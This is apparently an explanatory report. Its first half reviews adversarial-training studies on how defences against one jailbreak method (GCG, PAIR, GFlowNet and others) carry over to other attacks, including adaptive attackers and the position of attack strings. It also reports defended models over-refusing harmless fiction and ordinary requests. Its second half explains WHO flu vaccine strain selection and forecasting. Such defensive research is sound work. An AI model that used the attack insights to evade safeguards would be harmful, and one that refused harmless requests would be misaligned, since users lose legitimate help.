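The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of the target, each to refuse attacks from one method, and attacked every copy with every method. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with a row for each attack method and a column for each training set. Cells where the row and column share a name measure protection against the kind of attack the model trained on.

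| Attacks from | No defence | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.70 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

Stable-GFlowNet attacks still succeeded 22.53% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNet attacks, but GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks, which is one success in three runs of 1,024 prompts each.

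The bound in the first section can't describe this asymmetry, because total variation distance is the same in both directions. Suppose one training set contains only role-play, and another contains ten kinds of attack in equal shares, including role-play. The distance between them is 0.9 whichever one the developer trains on. But training on the ten kinds covers everything in the role-play set, while training on role-play alone leaves out nine-tenths of the other set. The developer needs to know what share of later attacks the training set covers, and a symmetric distance doesn't measure that.

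The 0.03% may be so low mostly because the broad set of attacks contains most of the narrow one. Both attackers started from the same language model and pursued similar rewards against the same target. If the sets do overlap this way, the defender was tested on attacks similar to those it had trained on, and the result is weak evidence about protection against families missing from training. The 22.53% is better evidence of cross-protection, since training on about 18 kinds of attack cut a far more varied attacker's success by three-quarters. Even that may overstate the cross-protection, because every training set also included the same standard safety examples, and the table has no column for training on those examples alone.

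The table omits Rainbow Teaming's attacks because their starting success rate is unreliable. Kwon and colleagues list it as 66.11% on the undefended model, but elsewhere they count 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and describe the method's success rate as low. The smaller figure is much more likely to be right. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against every trained model, so whether the drop was modest or dramatic depends on which starting figure is correct.

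The low yield also affects the columns, because methods with few successes supplied few distinct training prompts. For methods such as Jailbreak-R1, the researchers copied the prompts until there were about 900. The poor protection in the Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming columns may therefore be due more to a shortage of successful examples than to how each method searches. Meta's use of Rainbow Teaming for Llama 3 was a different exercise, and we can't judge from this result how well it went.

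The researchers used MMLU, the exam-style test, to check that training hadn't damaged the model, and accuracy stayed at about 60%. But exam questions rarely resemble attacks, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless stories or figures of speech, as the CHASE defender did, could still do well on MMLU. We therefore don't know whether the model reached 0.03% partly by refusing harmless requests.

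### Changing the search method or the position

In both experiments so far, the attack sets differed from one another in many ways at once. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, changed one thing at a time. They used language models fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to decide whether an email is spam or which of two chatbot replies is less harmful. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel an example it had previously labelled correctly.

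The training attacks came from GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients to find a short string of characters that causes an error. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. Recent and successful attacks were more likely to be selected. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5%.

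They then changed the attack.

| Trained against | Tested against | Did protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings at the end of the text | The same search, run for twice as many steps | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG strings at the end | Strings from BEAST, a weaker search that needs no gradients, at the end | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG strings at the end | GCG strings placed 90% of the way through | Mostly in larger models |
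| GCG strings at the end | GCG strings at the start | Not effectively, at any size |
| Random strings at the end | GCG strings at the end | Partly, and mainly in small models |

Changing the search method had little effect on protection as long as the attack string stayed in the same place. When the researchers kept the search method but moved the string to the start, protection failed even in the largest model they tested, which had about 12 billion parameters. A developer who grouped attacks by the algorithm that made them would have wrongly expected training on one GCG attack to protect against the other but not against BEAST.

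The result for the start position comes from a single training run, because that attack takes a lot of compute. The result for the 90% position is better supported. Larger models from Pythia, an open family built for research, kept most of their protection at that position, while smaller ones improved slowly or levelled off. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, protection carried over even in the smallest model when the task was spam detection, but not when it was the harder task of judging harmfulness. So the amount of cross-protection depends on the model and the task as well as on the attacks.

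Training on random strings, a weak attack, cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% in small models but helped larger models little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on crude cues, so just seeing odd characters at the end of a text helps them. Larger models may already cope with random characters and may need to train on stronger attacks to improve.

At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker's advantage was even larger when the attack differed from those used in training. It shrank as models grew, and the researchers think that the defender could eventually have the advantage with very large models.

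All these tests of cross-protection used classifiers, so they are more relevant to the filters that guard a chatbot than to the chatbot itself. Classifiers don't refuse requests, so training can't have protected them by making them refuse more often. The protection that carried over from GCG to BEAST must have come from something the classifiers learned about the attacked text.

### Training on harmful requests with no jailbreak

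*AttentionSwitch*, from November 2026, points the other way. Obidov and colleagues left the language model's own parameters alone and adjusted some of its attention heads, the components that decide which earlier parts of a text the model draws on at each step. Their method selects 20% of the heads and learns to turn each one's output up or down, depending on the input. The factor for a head is

$$\alpha = \exp\left[\lambda \tanh(z)\right], \qquad \lambda = \log 5$$

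where *z* is a number computed from what the head is currently looking for in the text. The factor ranges from a fifth to five, and at 1 it leaves the head unchanged. The method learns which heads to adjust and how to adjust them together, with only tens of thousands of new parameters.

The training set had 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In the standard version, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five requests with GCG strings. The researchers then repeated the training with all 15 harmful examples of a single kind. They tested every version on five models, with 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attack types, 500 ordinary requests and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The table gives averages over the five models.

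| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| All three kinds | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG strings only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

Training on fifteen plain harmful requests worked about as well as training on the mixture. The 0.2-point difference is too small to matter, since retraining on the mixture with three random seeds gave an average of 96.7%. Human-written jailbreaks alone did slightly better than either. The composition of the training set made almost no difference here, though it mattered a lot in CHASE.

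The nine attack types are less varied than they sound. Six add a string found by gradient-based search to the start or end of the prompt, and none uses translation or ciphers. Also, the undefended models already rejected 71% of the prompts.

Most of the test attacks came from searches that didn't account for the defence. Protection fell when attackers had access to the defended models. The version trained on plain requests rejected 94% of PAIR prompts in the ordinary test, but 82% when PAIR could read the defended model's replies. Its rejection rate against GCG fell from 96% to 89%. The weakest case was DeepSeek-7B, which rejected 71% of adaptive GCG attacks with the defence and 58% without it. These attackers still did worse than against the undefended models, so much of the protection was real, but the defence's advantage is smaller than it appears in the main results.

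The training method also matters. When Obidov and colleagues used the same 30 mixed examples to fine-tune all of each model's parameters, the models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, nearly the same as with the attention-head method, but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. A model that refuses nearly everything will score well even on attacks it wasn't trained on, so any claim that protection carried over needs to include the share of harmless requests the model answers.

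### Why plain requests were enough in one experiment and not in others

CHASE and the attention-head experiment both defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their results differed. In CHASE, the PAIR-trained defender also practised on about 800 plain harmful requests, yet the defender's score on persuasion attacks fell by only 4%. The attention-head method used 15 plain requests and raised the share of human-written jailbreaks that the model rejected from 72% to 98%. The experiments used different attacks, scores and ways of changing the model, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

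In Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment, training on plain questions didn't protect models against optimised strings. Those models hadn't previously learned to avoid the forbidden word, whereas the models in *AttentionSwitch* had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks had to suppress that behaviour. Training may carry over to new attacks more easily when it strengthens an existing behaviour than when it teaches a new one. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the attackers in the purple experiment had full access to the defended models and tried hard to break them.

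### Three explanations for cross-protection

One explanation is that attacks from different methods share components. Automated searches and human jailbreakers both tend to find stories, personas and appeals to authority, because these work. A model that learns to recognise a harmful request inside a story would resist every method that uses stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues favour this explanation and call the components "latent attack primitives". It fits the good results on AutoDAN, TAP and PAP and the failure on translation, which shares none of the components. An earlier study they cite found that 98% of jailbreaks collected from real users involved some kind of pretending, so learning to recognise a few components might protect against many attacks. The explanation fits less well with the result for the PAIR-trained defender, which gained little against TAP even though TAP builds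 on PAIR.

The model may instead learn to refuse the framing itself, whether or not the request is harmful. The CHASE defender answered 96% of safe questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters. It answered 76% of requests for definitions and 24% of prompts with figurative language. The researchers accept that the model classifies requests partly by their framing, but argue that this is justified because so many attacks use fiction. The GCG results also seem to show the model learning surface features, since protection depended on the position of the string. If this is the main explanation, an attacker can avoid the defence by choosing a framing that the developer didn't train on, while the model continues to refuse harmless requests that use the trained framing.

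The remaining explanation is that training strengthens a general refusal mechanism. Interpretability researchers have found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal representation. If attacks work by weakening the signal along that direction, amplifying it should help against many attacks at once, and plain harmful requests should be enough to train on. Both happened in *AttentionSwitch*. The method also tended to pick the same attention heads, with about 74% in common between training runs, compared with 20% by chance. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) provides weaker support. Its defence was designed to protect against attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful examples, but it also made the model more resistant to GCG, PAIR and TAP.

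A stronger refusal mechanism can't help much if the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful. This may be why it matters so much whether a test includes translation or ciphers, which can hide the content of a request as well as its tone. Stronger refusals also can't explain the results for the classifiers, which had no refusals to strengthen. There are probably several mechanisms, whose relative importance varies with the model and the attack.

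### An experiment that would separate them

The explanations make different predictions, which a fairly small experiment could test. It would train copies of one base model with the same method and the same harmful requests, varying only how the training set presents those requests. One copy would train on the plain requests, another on the same requests set in stories, and a third on those harmful stories plus harmless stories with helpful answers. Every copy would also train on the same ordinary requests, so that none could succeed by refusing everything.

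The test would include harmful stories written by a different method, persuasion attacks without stories, and harmless stories.

| Measurement | If attacks share components | If the model learns surface framing | If a general refusal mechanism grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against harmful stories after training on plain requests | Little | Little | Nearly as much as after training on stories |
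| Protection against persuasion after training on harmful stories | Little | Little | Substantial |
| Refusal of harmless stories after training on harmful stories | Small increase | Large increase | Small increase |
| Protection against harmful stories once harmless stories join the training set | Remains | Falls | Remains |

The first two measurements identify a general refusal mechanism, and the last two separate shared components from surface framing. *AttentionSwitch* comes close to the first measurement and CHASE to the third, but they used different training methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. The experiment should include adaptive attackers, because fixed prompts made protection look better in both studies. It should also cover several model sizes, because size mattered a lot when Howe and colleagues moved the string.

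A further check would be to compare the heads that the attention-head method adjusts in training on plain requests with those it adjusts in training on stories. If they were mostly the same, that would be evidence for a common mechanism. If they differed but the protection was equal, the model would have more than one way to resist the same attack.

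## How do health bodies choose the strains for a flu vaccine?

For decades, influenza laboratories have had a shared measure of how different two strains are, while researchers who test AI models have no equivalent for attacks. The measure guides the choice of strains for each vaccine, including those WHO recommended in September 2026 for the Southern Hemisphere's 2027 season.

### From a nose swab to a recommendation

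About 165 national influenza centres identify the viruses in swabs from people with flu symptoms and send a selection to WHO's collaborating centres. The five that focus on human flu are in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. These centres read the gene for the surface protein HA, sort the viruses by shared mutations into groups called clades and subclades, and test how well antibodies recognise the viruses.

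WHO brings experts together each February to advise on the flu vaccine for the northern hemisphere and each September to advise on the one for the southern hemisphere. For the September 2026 meeting, WHO (2026) invited people from its collaborating centres, national influenza centres, the laboratories that support vaccine regulators, a modelling centre, and a network that tracks influenza in animals. They reviewed where each virus was spreading and how well antibodies from vaccinated people recognised it.

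At these meetings, the experts decide whether the viruses have changed and whether the current vaccine would still protect against those likely to circulate over the next nine to twelve months. Any replacement must also be one that manufacturers can grow. In September 2025, no laboratory had a suitable version of subclade K, the late H3N2 variant. The experts therefore chose viruses from J.2.4, the group subclade K came from, for the 2026 Southern Hemisphere vaccine.

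Outsiders can't fully reconstruct these decisions because some of the evidence is confidential. In its February 2026 report, WHO thanks a research collaboration for sharing estimates of vaccine effectiveness in confidence. The report also lists the interests of nine advisers, four of whom declared that vaccine companies or their trade federation fund work in their research units. WHO concluded that none of these interests amounted to a conflict.

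### What changed for 2027

WHO published *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* on 25 September 2026. The new list keeps one of the three viruses in WHO's 2026 southern hemisphere recommendation and replaces the other two, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

| Group | Southern vaccine, 2026 | Southern vaccine, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
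| H1N1 | A/Missouri/11/2025 | A/Missouri/11/2025 |
| H3N2, egg-based vaccines | A/Singapore/GP20238/2024 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 |
| H3N2, other vaccines | A/Sydney/1359/2024 | A/Darwin/1415/2025 |
| B, egg-based vaccines | B/Austria/1359417/2021 | B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025 |
| B, other vaccines | B/Austria/1359417/2021 | B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 |

A vaccine strain's name gives the virus type, the place it was collected, a laboratory number and the year. WHO may name separate viruses for egg-based vaccines because influenza can mutate as it adapts to eggs. A manufacturer doesn't have to use the named virus itself, since WHO asks only for a virus "like" it.

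All the 2027 strains match those WHO recommended in February for the northern 2026–2027 season, and the February report gives the laboratory evidence for them. By then, subclade K had overtaken other H3N2 viruses in most regions. Influenza B was still uncommon worldwide, but two related groups, C.3 and C.3.1, were becoming more common in eastern Asia and North America. Antibodies against the old B strain recognised many of the viruses in these groups poorly.

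### What a ferret can measure

To compare two viruses, a laboratory needs antibodies raised against only one of them. Most people have had influenza several times, so their blood contains antibodies against many strains. Ferrets catch human influenza readily, and a laboratory can infect a ferret that has never had it with one of the two viruses. A few weeks later, the ferret's serum, the liquid part of its blood, contains antibodies against that virus alone.

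The standard test works because HA sticks to red blood cells and makes them clump together unless antibodies cover it. Technicians repeatedly dilute the serum by half and record the highest dilution that still prevents clumping, called the titre. A titre of 1,280 means the serum still prevented clumping when diluted 1,280 times, so a high titre means the antibodies recognise the HA strongly.

Suppose serum raised against the vaccine strain has a titre of 1280 against that strain and 80 against a new one. The antigenic distance is then

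$$D = \log_2\frac{1280}{80} = \log_2 16 = 4$$

The titres differ 16-fold, so the strains are four twofold steps apart. Counting in steps makes sense because the test repeatedly halves the concentration of the serum. A difference of one step could easily be measurement error.

The table shows results from WHO's February report for the viruses involved in the 2027 choice. The subclade K results cover six recent viruses, and the C.3 and C.3.1 results cover nine.

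| Ferret serum raised against | Titre against its own virus | Recent viruses tested | Titre against recent viruses | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/Croatia, a strain for the northern 2025–26 vaccine | 320 | Subclade K | 40 or less | 3 or more |
| A/Sydney, 2026 southern vaccine | 320 | Subclade K | 80 to 160 | 1 to 2 |
| A/Darwin/1415, 2027 southern vaccine | 640 | Subclade K | 320 to 1280 | −1 to 1 |
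| B/Austria, 2026 southern vaccine | 320 | C.3 and C.3.1 | 20 to 40 | 3 to 4 |
| B/Pennsylvania, 2027 southern vaccine | 80 | C.3 and C.3.1 | 80 to 320 | −2 to 0 |

A negative number means the serum recognised the recent virus better than the virus that had infected the ferret. On these figures, the case for replacing the B strain was stronger than for replacing the H3N2 strain. Serum against B/Austria had lost three or four steps, while serum against A/Sydney had lost only one or two. WHO judged that the A/Sydney serum still recognised many subclade K viruses well, but serum against A/Darwin/1415 recognised them better, and subclade K was already causing most H3N2 infections.

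### What human serum adds

Tests in ferrets show how two viruses differ, but the vaccine has to work in people who have already been exposed to many earlier strains. Laboratories therefore also test serum from people who have recently had the current vaccine. For the February 2026 meeting, they used 15 sets of serum from children, adults under 65 and older adults, who between them had received several types of vaccine.

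WHO summarises each set by its geometric mean titre, which averages the doubling steps instead of the raw numbers. For titres of 40, 80 and 640, the geometric mean is about 127, while the ordinary mean is 253 because the 640 pulls it up. As a rule of thumb, experts consider an update when the human titres fall by half or more. A fall by half is one step, which would mean little for a single ferret, but averaging over many people reduces the measurement error.

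The human results agreed with the ferret results for H3N2 and B, but not for H1N1. After vaccination, people's titres were significantly lower against many subclade K viruses than against the H3N2 vaccine strain, and most sets of serum did poorly against B viruses from C.3 and C.3.1. For H1N1, ferret serum raised against the northern vaccine strain recognised recent viruses well, but human titres were significantly lower against some of them. WHO still changed the northern H1N1 strain in February, to the A/Missouri virus already in the southern recommendation.

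Human serum can show that the existing vaccine is becoming a poorer match for circulating viruses, but it can't show how well a proposed replacement will work, because nobody has received it yet. The experts depend heavily on data from ferrets to assess the replacement.

An average can also hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose everyone has a titre of 80 against one strain, while half the people have a titre of 640 against a second strain and the other half have 10. The geometric mean is 80 for both strains. But if people need a titre of at least 40 to be well protected, nobody is vulnerable to the first strain and half the population is vulnerable to the second. Mixing everyone's serum before testing would be even more misleading, because the high titres would dominate the mixture and people would seem better protected against the second strain than the first.

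In *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza*, Jesse Bloom describes tests of neutralisation, which is how well serum stops a virus infecting cells, using serum from 95 people and many H3N2 strains. Strains spread faster when a larger share of people had low titres against them, but the titres of pooled serum showed no such relationship. Older neutralisation tests compare one serum with one virus at a time, while the newer one uses genetic sequencing to measure many viruses together. By late August 2026, the team had tested serum from more than 200 people against 78 H3N2 and 62 H1N1 strains. The lowest H3N2 titres were against some newer variants within subclade K, so even the updated vaccine strain had to protect against a virus that was still changing.

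### Turning titres into a map

A laboratory may test hundreds of viruses against dozens of sera, leaving some pairs untested. In 2004, Derek Smith and colleagues introduced antigenic cartography in *Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus*. The method uses these results to place viruses and sera as points on a map, with each serum close to the viruses it reacts with strongly. The University of Cambridge makes these maps for WHO's meetings.

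Let H_ij be the titre of serum *j* against virus *i*, and let H_j^max be the highest titre that serum *j* reaches against any virus. The distance that the map should show is

$$D_{ij} = \log_2\frac{H_j^{\max}}{H_{ij}}$$

A computer then moves the points around until the distances on the map, d_ij, are as close as possible to these targets. In its basic form, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}(D_{ij}-d_{ij})^2$$

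A result such as "less than 40" gives only a minimum distance, so the method penalises the map mainly for placing that virus too close. Only the distances on the map matter, not the directions. One unit of distance is one twofold step.

Each point has to fit many measurements, so a single bad test has limited effect. The map also gives estimates of titres nobody has measured. If a new virus lies four units from a serum whose highest titre is 1280, the expected titre is 80.

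Dividing by each serum's highest titre corrects for some sera being weaker or stronger than others, as the B strains show. Measured with serum against B/Austria, B/Pennsylvania is four steps away. Serum against B/Pennsylvania has a titre of 80 against its own virus and 40 against B/Austria, which suggests they are only one step apart. But the same serum reaches 320 against another C.3.1 virus. Measured from that higher titre, B/Austria is three steps away, and most of the asymmetry disappears. However, WHO described the serum as recognising the older B groups well, which fits the one-step distance better. The choice of baseline can therefore affect how broad a strain's protection appears.

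Smith and colleagues mapped 273 H3N2 viruses from 1968 to 2003 using 79 ferret sera, and found that two dimensions were enough to represent the antigenic differences between them. The viruses formed 11 clusters, which replaced one another over time. Antigenic change came in jumps while genetic change was fairly steady, so the number of mutations between two viruses doesn't reliably show how far apart they are antigenically. Embedding distance between attacks on AI models has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how a defence responds. A titre does, so a matrix of results for trained models against different attacks, like the one Kwon and colleagues produced, is closer to what influenza laboratories measure.

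### From recommendation to syringe

WHO advises on strains, and national or regional authorities approve the vaccines. In the European Union, an expert group considers WHO's evidence and recommends strains to manufacturers. Its advice for 2026–2027 appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (5 May 2026).

*Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* (Rockman and Laurie, 2025) describes the manufacturing steps from the perspective of the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus. Manufacturers make about 1.5 billion doses of seasonal vaccine a year, 89% of them in chicken eggs. A virus taken from a patient often grows poorly in eggs, so a laboratory mixes it with a fast-growing virus and selects offspring that have the patient virus's surface proteins and the fast-growing virus's internal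 genes. Offspring that pass further tests become candidate vaccine viruses.

Manufacturers then check how much vaccine each candidate yields and grow a starting stock, which takes three to four weeks for a new strain. Other laboratories prepare the reagents for measuring the vaccine's strength, and nobody can release a dose without these reagents. The first doses are ready 22 to 26 weeks after the announcement.

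To save time, laboratories prepare candidates for several strains before they know which one WHO will choose. If the strain hasn't changed, a manufacturer can start with the virus from the previous campaign. If it has changed and no candidate exists, the laboratories must do all the preparatory work in about eight weeks. The 2027 southern strains were an easy case because all of them were already in the northern recommendation and manufacturers had been working on them since February.

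### The cost of waiting

A later decision would let the experts see more of the virus's evolution, but Rockman and Laurie estimate that if WHO waited four more weeks, the Southern Hemisphere production period could shrink from about 23 weeks to between 12 and 14. The loss would exceed four weeks because a strain that emerges late probably has no candidate vaccine virus ready, so much of the preparation would begin only after the announcement.

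One late strain can hold up an entire flu vaccine, because each dose needs all its components. In February 2019, WHO postponed its H3N2 decision for the northern hemisphere vaccine by four weeks. In September 2017, WHO made its H3N2 recommendation for the southern hemisphere on time, but the available candidate virus yielded too little vaccine for CSL Seqirus, and a better one took another seven weeks. In both cases, production of the H3N2 component started five to seven weeks late, and the reagents used to test its potency were ready only about nine weeks after the new candidate viruses.

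However, the benefit of waiting may be small. Rockman and Laurie cite a modelling study in which a later decision would have helped in only one of nine northern hemisphere seasons. In that season, the evidence for a change appeared three to four months after the usual decision date, so a four-week delay would have been too short. The group that later dominated rose above 10% of viruses in July and reached 25% in August.

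The authors have a commercial interest in a long production period, and their figures are for a difficult case. If a strain chosen late already had a candidate and reagents ready, the vaccine might be delayed by little more than the four weeks. Newer technology could also shorten production. Updated mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 have become available 11 to 17 weeks after the variant was chosen. However, Rockman and Laurie estimate 10 to 22 weeks for an influenza strain that nobody had prepared for, and they expect mRNA timelines to end up similar to those of existing vaccines.

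### Should the vaccine match the expected strain?

WHO tries to match the vaccine to the strains it expects to circulate. Wu, Wein and Perelson (2005), in *Optimization of Influenza Vaccine Selection*, called this the "follow policy" and asked whether a different choice could protect people better. They questioned the policy because of the antigenic distance hypothesis, which holds that people's earlier vaccinations affect how they respond to the next one.

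If a new vaccine resembles last year's, existing antibodies may clear it before the body builds a strong new response. This does little harm if those antibodies also work against the virus people later encounter. But if that virus differs greatly from the one in last year's vaccine, both vaccines may protect people poorly.

Suppose the expected strain is two steps from last year's vaccine. Under the follow policy, health bodies would choose the expected strain. They might instead choose a strain three steps from last year's vaccine and one step from the expected strain, which would match less well but might provoke a stronger immune response. This year's choice also becomes part of people's vaccination history next year.

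Wu and colleagues treated each strain as a point in an abstract space and the yearly choices as a stochastic dynamic programme, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. In outline, if *h* is the population's history of vaccines and infections, *v* the vaccine strain and *e* the uncertain epidemic strain, the best value from year *t* onwards is

$$V_t(h) = \max_v \; \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,\text{protection}(h,v,e) + V_{t+1}(h')\,\right]$$

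where h′ is the history after this year's vaccine and epidemic. Solving this exactly means looking many years ahead. The researchers found that choosing the best strain for each year separately was nearly as good, and that the simpler follow policy was only slightly worse. Their results therefore gave WHO little reason to abandon it.

That conclusion depends on how the model represents immunity, and it assumes that the expected strain is a reasonable forecast. A small advantage for the alternative would also be hard to achieve in practice, because people of different ages have different exposure histories and WHO recommends one set of strains for everyone.

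### Commit now or defer?

*Repeated Commit-or-Defer Decisions with a Deadline* (Kornish and Keeney, 2008) examines when a committee should choose flu strains. At each meeting, the committee can commit to a strain or wait for more information, but every deferral leaves less time for production. The research appeared after the vaccine mismatch of the 2007–2008 season. According to INFORMS's *New Decision Model Seeks to Avert Flu Vaccine Mismatch of 2007-2008 Season* (2008), the research suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides the composition of American vaccines, should consider deferring some of its choices.

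A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a new strain will replace the old one. A matching dose is worth 1, a mismatched dose is worth *m*, and the committee picks the more likely strain. Committing now is then worth

$$1-(1-m)\min(p,\,1-p)$$

per planned dose. If the two strains are equally likely and a mismatched dose is half as good, this comes to 0.75. Suppose that waiting will move *p* to either 0.8 or 0.2. The committee would then choose correctly 80% of the time, and a dose would be worth 0.9. If deferral costs a share ℓ of the doses, it pays when

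$$0.9\,(1-\ell) > 0.75$$

which means when the loss is less than about 17%. Even perfect information would justify losing no more than 25% of the doses.

Now suppose *p* is already 0.9, and waiting will move it to 0.8 or 0.95. The committee would choose the new strain either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, so the committee may sensibly defer the choice for one component while committing to the others.

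Rockman and Laurie's estimates can be used to approximate how many doses would be lost by waiting, if we roughly assume that the number of doses falls in proportion to production time. Losing nine to eleven of 23 weeks would mean 39% to 48% fewer doses, a far larger loss than perfect information would justify here. With a candidate already prepared, losing only four weeks would mean about 17% fewer doses, which is close to breaking even. Preparing candidates in advance therefore reduces the number of doses lost by waiting.

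A later model, in *The Optimal Composition of Influenza Vaccines Subject to Random Production Yields*, also accounts for the risk that a new strain grows poorly. Keeping the old strain makes production more predictable, but the vaccine may protect less well. The best policy requires different levels of evidence for keeping a strain and for replacing it, and these levels don't steadily rise or fall as the deadline approaches. Calculations using values estimated from a historical case indicated that this policy could considerably improve public welfare.

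## How well are future strains forecast, and why have forecasts failed?

A vaccine committee's decision to commit or wait depends on *p*, the probability that a new strain will replace the old one. Forecasters estimate *p* from viruses that laboratories have already sequenced, about a year before the season's peak. The simplest method is the persistence forecast, which assumes that today's strains will still be circulating in the same proportions next year. It requires no modeling, so a forecasting model is useful only if it is more accurate.

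### Fitness and next year's shares

In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecasts a strain's share of next year's viruses from its current share and its fitness. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* defines fitness as the growth rate of the number of infections. If strain *i* has a share x_i and a fitness f_i per year, its share a year later is

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\,e^{f_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{f_j}}$$

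In the numerator, each strain grows exponentially, and dividing by the denominator makes the new shares add up to 100%. Suppose a new strain makes up 10% of viruses and its fitness is 1.5 higher than the old strain's. Since e^1.5 is about 4.5, after a year the new strain grows to 0.45 while the old one stays at 0.90. The new strain's share is then 0.45 out of 1.35, or 33%. After another year it would be 69%. If every strain had the same fitness, the shares would never change, so the persistence forecast is a special case of the model.

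Estimating fitness is the hard part. Łuksza and Lässig estimated it from the mutations in each strain's HA gene. Their model raised a strain's estimated fitness for mutations at antibody-binding sites that helped the virus escape immunity to earlier strains, and lowered it for mutations elsewhere, which tend to damage the protein slightly. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, the model predicted with 93% accuracy which groups of viruses would grow and with 76% accuracy which would decline.

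This test doesn't apply to the persistence forecast, which never predicts growth or decline. A forecaster who always predicted growth would be right about all the growing groups and none of the declining ones, an average of 50%, compared with about 85% for the model. But predicting the direction is easier than predicting the share. In the example, the new strain would reach 23% with a fitness advantage of 1 and 45% with an advantage of 2. Both count as growth, but a committee might keep the old strain at 23% and replace it at 45%.

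The model also can't forecast a strain that doesn't exist yet, because a strain with a share of zero stays at zero however high its fitness is. The WARDEN training method has the same limitation with attack families missing from its training set.

### Reading growth from the family tree

Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014), in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, estimated fitness without knowing anything about influenza. They built a family tree from the sequences and looked for viruses in parts of the tree with many recent branches. A lineage that has branched a lot has probably been spreading well, and its descendants may inherit the advantage. Their index for virus *i* adds up the length of all the branches around it and gives less weight to distant ones:

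$$\lambda_i = \int_{\text{tree}} e^{-d(i,s)/\tau}\,ds$$

Here d(i,s) is the distance along the tree from virus *i* to a point *s*, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A piece of branch at distance τ counts 37% as much as one right next to the virus. When Neher and colleagues tested the method on past H3N2 data, it made informative predictions in 16 of 19 years. In 30% of cases, it identified the lineage that led to the next season's viruses nearly as well as possible.

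Lässig and Łuksza reviewed the method in *Can we read the future from a tree?* (2014) and explained that in an adapting population, today's individuals descend from ancestors with high fitness. However, later researchers questioned how much of the method's success came from forecasting evolution. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues (2021) followed individual mutations to see which ones eventually spread to the whole population. The best predictor was a mutation's current share of the viruses. Chance alone would produce this result, because a mutation found in 30% of viruses would then have about a 30% chance of taking over. Knowing that a mutation was at a site where antibodies bind, or that its carriers scored highly on the tree index, helped very little, so it was hard to forecast single mutations much better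 than persistence did.

Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that viruses with a high tree index still tend to be closer to the next season's viruses than an average virus is, because they tend to have a typical sequence for their time. A method can therefore help choose a vaccine strain even if it can't predict which mutations will spread.

New variants often fail even after they begin to spread. *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* counted 44 groups, each with a new mutation at an antibody site, that reached 10% of sampled viruses between 2006 and 2018. Only 18 later held at least 20% for 45 days or more. One reason may be that each virus carries many mutations at once, some of them harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, a large antigenic change succeeds only if it occurs in a virus with few harmful mutations elsewhere.

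### Better measurements and shorter lead times

Laboratory tests can improve the estimates of fitness. In *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues (2020) found that models forecast better when they used laboratory measurements of antigenic drift than when they inferred drift from sequences. They scored each forecast by how many amino acids separated the predicted viruses from the real ones a year later. The best models used measured drift and also accounted for harmful mutations, and on average they beat the persistence forecast.

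A shorter lead time helps any model because errors in its fitness estimates have less time to compound. Suppose forecasters know only that the strain starting at 10% has a yearly advantage between 1 and 2. They can predict that its share will be between 23% and 45% after a year, or between 15% and 23% after six months.

Forecasters also start from old data. Huddleston and Bedford report that sequences become public about three months after doctors collect the samples. In that time, a strain with an advantage of 1.5 would grow from a 10% share to about 14%. In their tests on H3N2, shorter lead times improved forecasts more than faster sequencing did. Faster sequencing mainly reduced uncertainty about the current shares.

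### Forecasting the match as well as the strain

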